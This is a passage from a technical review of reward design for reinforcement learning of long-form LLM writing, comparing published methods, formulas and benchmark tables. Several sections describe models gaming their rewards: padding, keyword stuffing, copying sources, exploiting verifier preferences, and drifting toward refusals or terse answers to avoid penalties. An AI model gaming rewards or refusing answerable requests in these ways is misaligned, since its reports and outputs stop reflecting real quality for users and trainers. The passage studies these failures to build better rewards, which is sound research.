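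For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 2 with a reward for correct answers only. The calibrated model was at least as accurate as this copy and had a much smaller calibration error, the average gap between the reader's confidence and the share of correct answers. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions from outside the training data.

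The calibrated model also did better than the model trained for correctness on a new task, writing biographies of 500 people. A language model checked each claim and its stated confidence, and the calibrated model scored higher on both accuracy and calibration. Its training had scored each paragraph on a single question, but it expressed doubt about other claims too. This is more direct evidence of transfer from short answers to long text than most of the abstention experiments provide. The model can also express doubt about individual claims instead of refusing to write the whole biography.

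Some of the gain in accuracy came from vagueness. Band and colleagues say their models made more claims that were correct but less precise. In their example biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for correctness gives six dates or decades, while the calibrated version gives none but expresses certainty that Byrne had "a profound impact" on Formula One cars.

The reward doesn't cover completeness, organisation or claims irrelevant to the question. A one-word paragraph would also earn close to the maximum if the word were the right answer. The model probably kept writing paragraphs because it had learned to do so by imitation and the KL penalty discouraged change. Unlike Dual-GRPO, the method penalises a confident wrong guess heavily, so a name alone is a good choice only when the model is nearly certain.

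### Turning open-ended tasks into multiple choice

Requests for stories or advice have no short reference answer, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns such preferences into questions with a checkable answer. The model receives a request and two existing responses in random order, reasons about them and chooses A or B. The reward is 1 if it picks the response that the dataset marks as better and 0 otherwise.

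The verifier checks only a letter, so this reward says nothing about how the model itself writes. Zhang and colleagues report that training on these questions alone led to a collapse in response length. They therefore added a reward model that scored the model's own responses to a small sample of ordinary requests:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{choice}=\text{preferred}]\big]+0.1\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

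The first part used about 20,000 preference pairs and the second used 5% of a set of about 20,000 requests.

The model may not have stopped writing long text. Zhang and colleagues' length curve comes from the training prompts, which are multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is a single letter. To show that the model's writing had collapsed, they would need to measure the length of its stories or essays. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' medical experiments, one model trained on multiple choice kept its other formats and another largely lost them, so either result is possible here.

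The table gives the average score across seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following. The reward-model column gives the scores after training with a reward model on all the ordinary requests.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Multiple choice and a little reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
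| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The new method's lead over reward-model training was larger for the first two models, which had already learned to reason at length before answering, than for the Qwen instruct model. Nearly three quarters of the first model's 3.29-point lead came from AlpacaEval and a creative-writing test. The Qwen instruct model scored slightly lower on both tests with the new method than with reward-model training, so its 0.50-point lead isn't evidence of better writing.

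The preference pairs alone do not explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained the first model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, it averaged only 33.77. They suggest that comparing responses teaches the model what makes one better, which it then applies to its own writing.

The main comparison doesn't isolate that effect, since the new method also used a reward model on 5% of the requests. Yin and colleagues improved chat responses with only 1,000 open-ended requests, about the size of that 5% sample. A run with the sample alone would show how much the multiple-choice questions added. The experiment suggests that learning to judge can help a reasoning model write, but only the reward model rewards the writing directly.

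### Checking keywords and style against a reference

A developer who has a good long answer for each prompt can break it into short pieces and check the model's answer against them. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages two scores, one for content and one for style.

For content, GPT-4o-mini identifies the key points that a good answer must cover, then picks keywords of one or two words for each point from the reference. These make up about 15% of the reference's words. During training, a program finds the keywords in the model's response and compares their order with the order in the reference. The score is

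$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the sequences of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and the response, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both in the same order. With three references per prompt, the program uses the best match for each point.

Suppose the keywords for one point are "Nintendo", "Japan" and "1985". A response with each word once, in that order, scores 1. If it goes through the list twice, the common sequence still has three words but the response has six, so the score drops to 0.5. If it has each word once but in reverse order, the common sequence has only one word, so the score is one third.

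The penalty for repetition was essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long responses that included as many keywords as possible. Its average on five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, which was no better than training with no content reward (18.1) and well below the full method (31.1).

For style, GPT-4o-mini writes short Python programs that check features of the reference such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The style score is the weighted sum of the results. Removing the style score lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.3.

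The table gives averages on the same five benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 base models. Imitation means supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

| Training | Prompts | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with keywords and style | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

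The new reward also helped models that had already learned to follow instructions. It raised the 3-billion-parameter instruct version's score from 29.3 to 36.4, while training with the reward model raised it to 33.7. Compared with imitation on ten times the data, the new reward scored 0.6 points higher for the smaller base model and 1.3 points higher for the larger. Jiang and colleagues call this advantage substantial, but the saving in data is more impressive than the difference in scores.

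Building the training data cost about $21 in model calls, and the checks added 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. The main expense for someone starting from scratch would be the long references. Their quality also affects the result. When Llama3-70B-Instruct wrote the references and checks instead of GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model's average fell to 28.9, about the same as with the reward model.

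The keywords don't show whether a sentence is true. "Nintendo did not release the game in Japan in 1985" contains all three keywords in order, and so does a bare list of them. The length check should usually catch the list, but the false sentence could earn full marks. A response could also add false claims that contain none of the keywords without losing any content reward. Jiang and colleagues also leave tone unchecked, arguing that the content reward captures it indirectly, though a list of names and dates carries little information about tone.

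## How to reward the long answer itself

A trainer can also score a long answer directly. A program or a judging model can check whether its claims are true and cover what the question asks for, whether the model wrote the sentences itself, and whether the text reads well. A model trained on only one of these checks usually gets worse at something else, so the more successful methods combine accuracy with a measure of content or usefulness.

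### Checking every claim

A reward for precision, the share of claims that are true, can favour short answers. Suppose a model's most reliable claim has a 90% chance of being true, and the chance falls steadily to 60% for its tenth. An answer with only the first claim has an expected precision of 90%, while an answer with all ten has 75%. Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta use the smoothed precision $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ is the total. With this reward the longer answer scores higher, at an expected 0.68 compared with 0.45 for the single claim. Adding ten more claims with a 40% chance each would lower the score to 0.55, so the reward still discourages guessing.

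Their full reward adds terms for detail and relevance:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[y\succ y_{\text{ref}}].$$

As before, $T$ is the total number of claims and $F$ is the number that evidence supports. The last term is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer $y$ to the untrained model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

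The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of its own sampled responses to about 3,000 prompts, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts. The table gives averages over six tests of long factual answers. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the starting model.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
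| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper warns that a precision reward leads to much shorter answers, but in its own table the answers trained with that reward contain more supported claims, perhaps because of the smoothing. The answers did become less relevant, and the detail term made this worse because it counts general facts as much as useful ones. At $\lambda=0.1$, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, close to the 0.1 for winning the relevance comparison, and the win rate fell below 50% again.

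Adding the relevance term lowers precision only slightly and restores the win rate, so the team rewarded both precision and relevance when training their main model. Its win rate ranged from 47.1% to 65.2% across the six tests. A model trained on preference pairs with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

VeriScore produced both the reward and the final accuracy scores, although with different underlying models, and no people checked the answers. A model that had learned to exploit VeriScore's method could therefore score well in the final test too. The reward also takes a lot of compute, since checking claims during training used 32 GPUs, as many as updating the model did.

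### One point for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward, which gives an answer 1 point if a verifier finds no error in it and 0 otherwise. (The first author here is Tong Chen, not Xilun Chen.) It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program finds up to ten web pages for each prompt and stores them. The prompts are real user requests that call for facts.
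2. When the model answers, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.

This method is two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward because it reads the answer once instead of checking each claim separately. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns each average two tests, and the third gives length-controlled win rates.

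| Reward | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 87.2 |
| Judge's rating of quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 82.2 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 88.7 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 85.2 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing false ones. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", but its share of correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA, a science test.

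The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks because the VeriScore baseline had no relevance term, the part of the Meta team's reward that protects usefulness. The researchers stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, yet the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. Either the rule didn't apply to that run or the table shows a checkpoint that violated it.

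A refusal contains no error, so it earns as much as a correct answer, and no answer can have a higher expected reward than refusing. Only the KL penalty stops the model from refusing everything. Pham and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that maximises a reward $R$ under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

For the 8-billion-parameter model, $\beta$ was 0.001, so the ideal policy multiplies the probability of an error-free answer by $e^{1000}$ relative to one with an error. It therefore drops answers with errors and keeps the others in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model writes a brief, always correct answer 1% of the time and a full answer 99% of the time, and 5% of the full answers have no errors. After training, it would write the brief answer 17% of the time, because $0.01/(0.01+0.99\times0.05)\approx0.17$.

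Real training doesn't come close to this ideal, but Tong Chen and colleagues saw the same drift. With $\beta=0.001$, one model in their ablations wrote very short, uninformative answers, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the larger model used 0.001 without this problem, so researchers have to find the right value by experiment.

The policy also exploited rewards that gave partial credit. When the verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the policy adopted styles that the verifier rated higher. When the reward was the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the policy added true but less relevant statements. The binary reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented date that none of the stored pages mentions would pass.

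### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward the model for including known facts as well as for avoiding false ones. The team, at Baidu, do all the searching before training:

1. The starting model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
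3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

If an answer agrees with $a$ items on the checklist, contradicts $b$ and leaves out $m$, the main part of its reward is

$$R=\kappa\,\frac{a}{a+b+m}+\gamma\,\frac{a}{a+b}+\mu\,\bar s,$$

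where $\bar s$ is the truthfulness model's average score over all claims in the answer, and the weights $\kappa$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ add up to 1. An answer that agrees with six items, contradicts two and omits four scores 0.5 for recall and 0.75 for precision on the checklist.

The next table shows how each part affects Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics. The win rates are against the starting model on two other tests, LongFact and Factory.

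| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate, LongFact (%) | Win rate, Factory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 50 by definition | 50 by definition |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Both ($\kappa=\gamma=1/4$, $\mu=1/2$) | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

When trained on the truthfulness score alone, the model left out nearly half the facts it used to include on LongWiki, although its recall on LongFact hardly changed. The score is a plain average with no smoothing, so it favours an answer that makes a single safe claim, but adding the checklist removes that incentive.

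The win rates are very high partly because the opponent was weak, a base model with ten examples in its prompt. But an instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6% of its LongFact comparisons after training. Its recall rose from 41% to 69%, so the judge may have been responding to greater length as well as better content.

Calculating the reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 seconds for VeriScore under the same conditions, and needed about 1,450 input tokens instead of 334,000. The preparation took 20 hours, but its results can be reused for several training runs. The main limitation is that the checklist includes only facts that the starting model mentioned in at least one of its eight answers, so the recall reward gives no credit for any other fact, even one that clearly belongs in the answer.

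### Rubrics for coverage

A rubric written from the question and a source can include points that the model never mentions. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such rubric for each of 4,000 training prompts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists and kept at most 25 points. These rubrics stay fixed during training, unlike the evolving rubrics for search agents.

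Each point is either required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing}\\ 0.8+0.2\,o_c/o_t & \text{if none is missing,}\end{cases}$$

or simply 0.8 if the complete answer has no optional points to cover. With four required and two optional points, an answer that covers three required and both optional points scores 0.6. One that covers all four required points and one optional point scores 0.9.

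Wang and colleagues combined this with a grounding score $G$, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and with a relevance score like the Meta team's. They trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards. The first three result columns in the table show results on FACTS Grounding, where the prompt supplies a source, averaged over two judges. The last column shows the win rate against a fixed opponent on creative-writing requests.

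| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage (%) | Factual sentences | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.7 | 60.3 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| $G$ | 81.3 | 42.9 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| $G$, detail and relevance | 70.7 | 55.1 | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 61.0 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1\times$ relevance | 58.0 | 75.5 | 15.4 | 29.2 |
| $C$ | 25.1 | 85.1 | 28.4 | 37.6 |

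The grounding reward alone halved the number of factual sentences and made creative writing worse. The coverage reward alone tripled the number of factual sentences, but only a quarter of the model's answers had no unsupported sentences. The reward with all three parts improved both accuracy and coverage.

The same pattern appeared in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The two rewards without a rubric raised its share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 50% on average over four tests, but coverage fell from 36% to about 20%. In early runs with the grounding reward, answers shrank within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers.

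The four-test averages for Qwen are less reliable than the figures in the table. On biographies written without a source, Qwen's coverage was about 39% before training and about 4% in all five trained versions. The DeepSeek model scored 5% before training, so Qwen's starting score looks unusually high.

Training and testing used the same kind of rubric and the same judging instructions, so some of the gain in coverage may come from the model learning what these rubrics usually include. Creative writing provides a more independent check, but the judge may have favored longer stories.

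### Credit for sentences the model wrote itself

A model can produce a complete, fully supported answer by copying. Pham and colleagues tried to stop their models from copying or writing empty sentences, but the obvious fixes led to other problems. A KL penalty reduced copying but increased refusals. When they subtracted a penalty for copied words, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer about 80% of the questions.

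GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues measured the effect in samples from untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 75.5% of the informative, supported ones more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Their method, authored-sentence credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately:

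$$r_s=\mathbf{1}[c(y_s)<0.5]\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,q)<0.5]\;\phi\big(g(y_s,P)\big),\qquad \phi(p)=\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\Big\}.$$

- $c(y_s)$ is the sentence's copy share. A sentence with half or more of its words copied gets nothing.
- $g(y_s,q)$ is the checker's probability that the question alone supports the sentence, so an empty (vacuous) sentence gets nothing either.
- $g(y_s,P)$ is the probability that the source passages support the sentence. The function $\phi$ turns this into credit, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty.

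ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in the group. The token that ends the answer has an advantage of zero, so the reward doesn't directly train the model to stop early.

The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over five sets of questions. The first column gives the share of the model's own sentences that a separate judge found unsupported. The sentence-level reward resembles ASC but has no tests for copying or emptiness.

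| Training | Errors in own sentences (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| Supported sentences, KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| The same with a copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence-level reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

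Across four models and five sets of questions, ASC cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. People who checked answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found that 24.8% of sentences were unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

Removing either new test made the Qwen model's answers worse. Without the copying test, the model copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Without the emptiness test, its error rate on ExpertQA doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.

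Readers may notice less improvement than these figures suggest. Two judging models preferred ASC's answers over those of the starting model 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, and coverage of the reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Human readers compared 75 pairs of answers, preferring ASC's in 22 and the starting model's in 12 and rating the other 41 as ties. The difference between 22 and 12 could be due to chance.

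ASC adds one short call to the checker for each sentence the model wrote itself, and training a 9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs. A model could still exploit ASC by closely paraphrasing the source, but the trained models produced fewer near-copies than before in 17 of 20 settings. A more practical problem is that ASC doesn't reward refusals, so the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the starting model's refusals. ASC also suits only tasks that have a source text and where users don't want exact quotations.

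### Writing quality and style

A judging model can reward readability, structure and helpfulness but may barely penalize errors. Tong Chen and colleagues give an example in which correcting a false statement raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. In their experiment, training Qwen3-8B on such ratings left its AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, increased the share of false claims and lowered its score for following exact instructions by 5 points. Qwen3-8B had already had extensive training as an assistant, so it had less to gain from a quality reward than the base models in the chat experiments.

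For this reason, quality works better as a small part of the reward for factual text. Li and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1 and subtract points for excessive length. For stories and other writing where facts matter less, quality can count for more. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a method for training models to write very long texts, combines rewards for quality, length and format. Without the length reward, a model can raise its score by padding, because quality judges often score longer text higher.

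Simple code can also reward surface features, such as sentence and paragraph lengths close to those in human writing. This takes very little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But unnatural text can easily match an average. If the target is 20 words per sentence, a text in which every sentence has exactly 20 words gets the full reward, and so does one that alternates between 5 and 35. Rewarding the spread of lengths as well would rule out both, but a text that matches human writing on all these measures can still be false or pointless, so these rewards make sense only alongside a reward for content.

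### One question under three rewards

Suppose a user asks how Super Mario came about, and the source reads: "Super Mario was created in Japan by Shigeru Miyamoto of Nintendo. The character first appeared in the 1981 arcade game Donkey Kong." The rubric requires the country, the creator and the first game, and the year is optional. A model samples four answers:

- **Terse:** "Super Mario comes from Japan."
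- **Copied:** both sentences of the source, word for word.
- **Full:** "Shigeru Miyamoto, a designer at Nintendo in Japan, invented Mario. He made his debut in Donkey Kong, which reached arcades in 1981."
- **Full with an error:** the same two sentences, but with the year 1983.

The table assumes that the checkers always give correct verdicts with full confidence, and that every answer except the terse one wins the relevance comparison. The rubric reward is $0.5G+0.4C+0.1\times$ relevance.

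| Answer | Binary reward | Rubric reward | ASC credit for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Copied | 1 | 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| Full | 1 | 1.00 | 1, 1 |
| Full with an error | 0 | 0.42 | 1, 0 |

The first three answers get the same binary reward. Since a longer answer can only add a risk of error, a model that isn't certain of the year does best to keep its answer short.

Under the rubric reward, the full answer is worth attempting if the model has at least a 32% chance of getting the year right, because $0.32\times1.00+0.68\times0.42\approx0.61$. But copying the source earns just as much with no risk.

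ASC is the only one of the three that penalises copying. The mean credit across the seven sentences is 4/7, so each credited sentence gets an advantage of +0.87 and each of the others gets −1.15. The first sentence of the answer with the wrong year still becomes more likely. A second sentence has a positive expected advantage if it has more than a 57% chance of being supported. However, the terse sentence gets the same advantage as each sentence of the full answer, so ASC doesn't favour completeness.

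Adding a coverage score to ASC would rank the full answer above the terse and copied ones. None of these papers tested that combination, but it would be worth trying on tasks that supply a source.

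## How to mix tasks, order the training stages and limit drift

Once a trainer has a reward for each task, they must still choose how many prompts of each kind to use, in what order to use them, and how far to let the model move from its starting point. Mixing open-ended requests into training on checkable questions is the best-supported choice. A KL penalty measured only on short questions does little to protect long-form writing.

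### Half maths, half chat

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three mixtures of 5,000 prompts, half checkable and half open-ended. A reward model always scored the open-ended half, and either a verifier or the same reward model scored the checkable half. The table includes two of their single-source runs for comparison. AIME scores are averaged over three years of the competition.

| Prompts | Reward for checkable half | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
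|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| The same, other random seed | Reward model | 80.6 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| Maths and chat | Verifier | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web and chat | Verifier | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Chat only | No checkable half | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

When the reward model scored everything, replacing half of the maths problems with chat requests left the MATH500 score unchanged and added 19.7 points on AlpacaEval, about three quarters of the gain from replacing all of them.

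The paper concludes that using a verifier on the maths half of the mixture helps a little with competition problems but makes chat somewhat worse. The gain on competition problems is doubtful, because the mixture without a verifier scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME when it was rerun with a different seed, level with the verifier mixture. The decline in chat is more credible, since the verifier mixture scored at least 6 points lower on AlpacaEval than either run without one.

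The maths problems probably didn't harm chat performance in either mixture. Over 60 updates on a half-chat mixture, the model learns from about 30,700 chat responses, the same number as in the chat-only run on 3,000 requests. That run scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the verifier mixture. The mixture with one reward model scored higher than both, so scoring whole maths solutions may have taught the model something about writing.

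Adding more chat requests may have helped mainly because it meant more updates. The run on 5,000 requests scored only 45.1 on AlpacaEval after 40 updates, slightly below the final score of the run on 3,000, which had 30 updates in all. The larger run pulled ahead only in its last 20 updates. Maths required much less of this training. MATH500 was already at 76.4 with 1,000 chat requests and reached only 79.2 with 5,000.

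### Putting rewards on one scale

A verifier's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, while a reward model's scores can differ by many points. Suppose two responses to a maths problem earn 0 and 1, and two responses to a chat request earn 4 and 12. The maths rewards are ±0.5 from the average for their prompt, and the chat rewards are ±4 from theirs. In PPO, the chat request then has eight times as much influence on the update. Normalising over the whole batch doesn't help, because it divides both by the same number.

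Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the runs that also used a verifier, so a score of ±4 would become ±0.2. They report no other divisor. The two maths-and-chat mixtures they compare therefore differ in the relative weight of the chat half as well as in the maths reward. A smaller divisor might have recovered some of the lost AlpacaEval points.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so both pairs in the example get advantages of ±1 without rescaling. But two chat responses scoring 8.0 and 8.1 also get ±1, even if the difference is noise. When a trainer adds two rewards for the same response, the reward with the larger spread still dominates.

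The right balance can also change during training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found that a format reward levelled off within about 50 steps while accuracy kept fluctuating. Their method, RECAP, mixes general tasks back into reasoning training and adjusts the weight of each objective as it goes. The weight of objective $k$ out of $K$ is

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k},$$

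where $\mu_k$ is the average loss over a recent window of steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ the average over the window before it, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much the loss fluctuated. The temperature $T$, set to 5, controls how strongly the weights differ. In a vision-language model, training on maths alone lowered performance on a perception task by 7%, while RECAP raised it by 2%.

RECAP's formula can give long-form writing less weight as it gets worse. An objective that has levelled off has $s_k\approx1$. If the loss on summaries rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the first term is 0.67 and the second about 0.14, so summaries have $s_k\approx0.81$ and get less weight than the levelled-off objective. At $T=5$ the difference is tiny (0.98 against 1.02), which suggests that most of RECAP's benefit comes from the general data rather than the reweighting. A fixed minimum share for long-form prompts would be simpler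 and safer.

### The order of stages

Yin and colleagues also trained in two stages of 60 updates each, starting the second from the final checkpoint of the first.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | None | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, reward model | Maths, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
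| Maths, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |

After chat training, a maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9 points, but a stage on questions from many fields lowered it by less than 1. Narrow tasks may do more damage because their updates all push towards the same kind of response, while varied questions keep more kinds of response in use. But the two stages also used different verifiers, and the Arena-Hard score did not fall after the maths stage. The 9-point drop is much larger than the 1.5-point difference between the two seeds of the mixed run, but each sequence ran only once. The result is a reason to prefer varied questions in a late verifier stage, though it doesn't prove that narrow ones erase chat skills.

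Training on chat first and then on web questions gave the best AlpacaEval score of any combined run, though it took twice as many updates as training on a mixture. Putting chat last gave a lower score. The same chat stage reached 61.2 on AlpacaEval when it started from the base model, but about 50 when it followed a verifier stage.

Nvidia's developers have tried preference training both before and after instruction following. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained on human preferences first and then on exact instructions, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They report that the later stages rarely lowered earlier scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) moves preference training after instruction following and a stage covering several subjects, and argues that the best order depends on the model. It also adds a distillation stage, which combines the skills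 of specialised models and recovers scores that earlier stages had lowered. The second recipe also changed the data and tasks, so the two reports don't show which order is better.

Small trials are a better guide for mixing tasks than a general rule. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models on several social tasks and found that training on one task could improve another, leave it unchanged or badly damage it. The effect of one task on a second often differed from the effect of the second on the first.

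Order also matters within a long-form stage. In Lei, Li and colleagues' *Writing-RL* (2025), a judge compares each new article with a reference and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the reference is far better than anything the model can write, every attempt scores 0 and the reward gives no guidance. Each prompt therefore starts with the weakest of several references and moves to a stronger one whenever the model wins. The average score on three long-form benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from writing examples, and from 84.0 to 87.3 for a Llama model. These gains also reflect the choice of prompts, so they don't measure the effect of the schedule alone.

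### What a KL penalty can protect

GRPO's KL penalty covers only the training prompts. Suppose a model starts its summaries with a full sentence 95% of the time before training and 5% of the time afterwards. The KL divergence for that one choice is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx2.65.$$

If every training prompt is a short question, this change adds nothing to the penalty. If one prompt in ten asks for a summary and the penalty coefficient is 0.04, the change adds about $0.1\times0.04\times2.65\approx0.01$, which is small next to a reward of 1. Adding long-form prompts helps mainly because the trainer can reward good answers to them.

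Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove how small the drift must be to guarantee an old skill:

$$|\eta_{\text{before}}-\eta_{\text{after}}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H D}{2}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average score on the old task, $B$ is the range of possible scores and $H$ is the maximum length in tokens. $D$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's responses, so $HD$ is the total drift over a response. For scores between 0 and 1, a total drift of 0.02 limits the drop in average score to 0.1. A total drift of 2.65 gives a limit of 1.15, which guarantees nothing because the score can't drop by more than 1. The formula doesn't include drift on the new task.

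A penalty can protect an old task more directly if the trainer computes it on that task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) freezes a copy of the model before each new task, uses the copy to generate examples of earlier tasks, and penalises divergence on those examples. This method led to the least forgetting of those compared, and the model's own samples worked as well as real data. Some of the evidence comes from a tiny model learning tasks such as sorting and addition. In its more realistic tests, the paper used a penalty coefficient of 10, 250 times the one in the summary example. For writing, a trainer could have the starting model answer a few hundred summary requests and penalise drift on those answers.

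### How much reinforcement learning forgets

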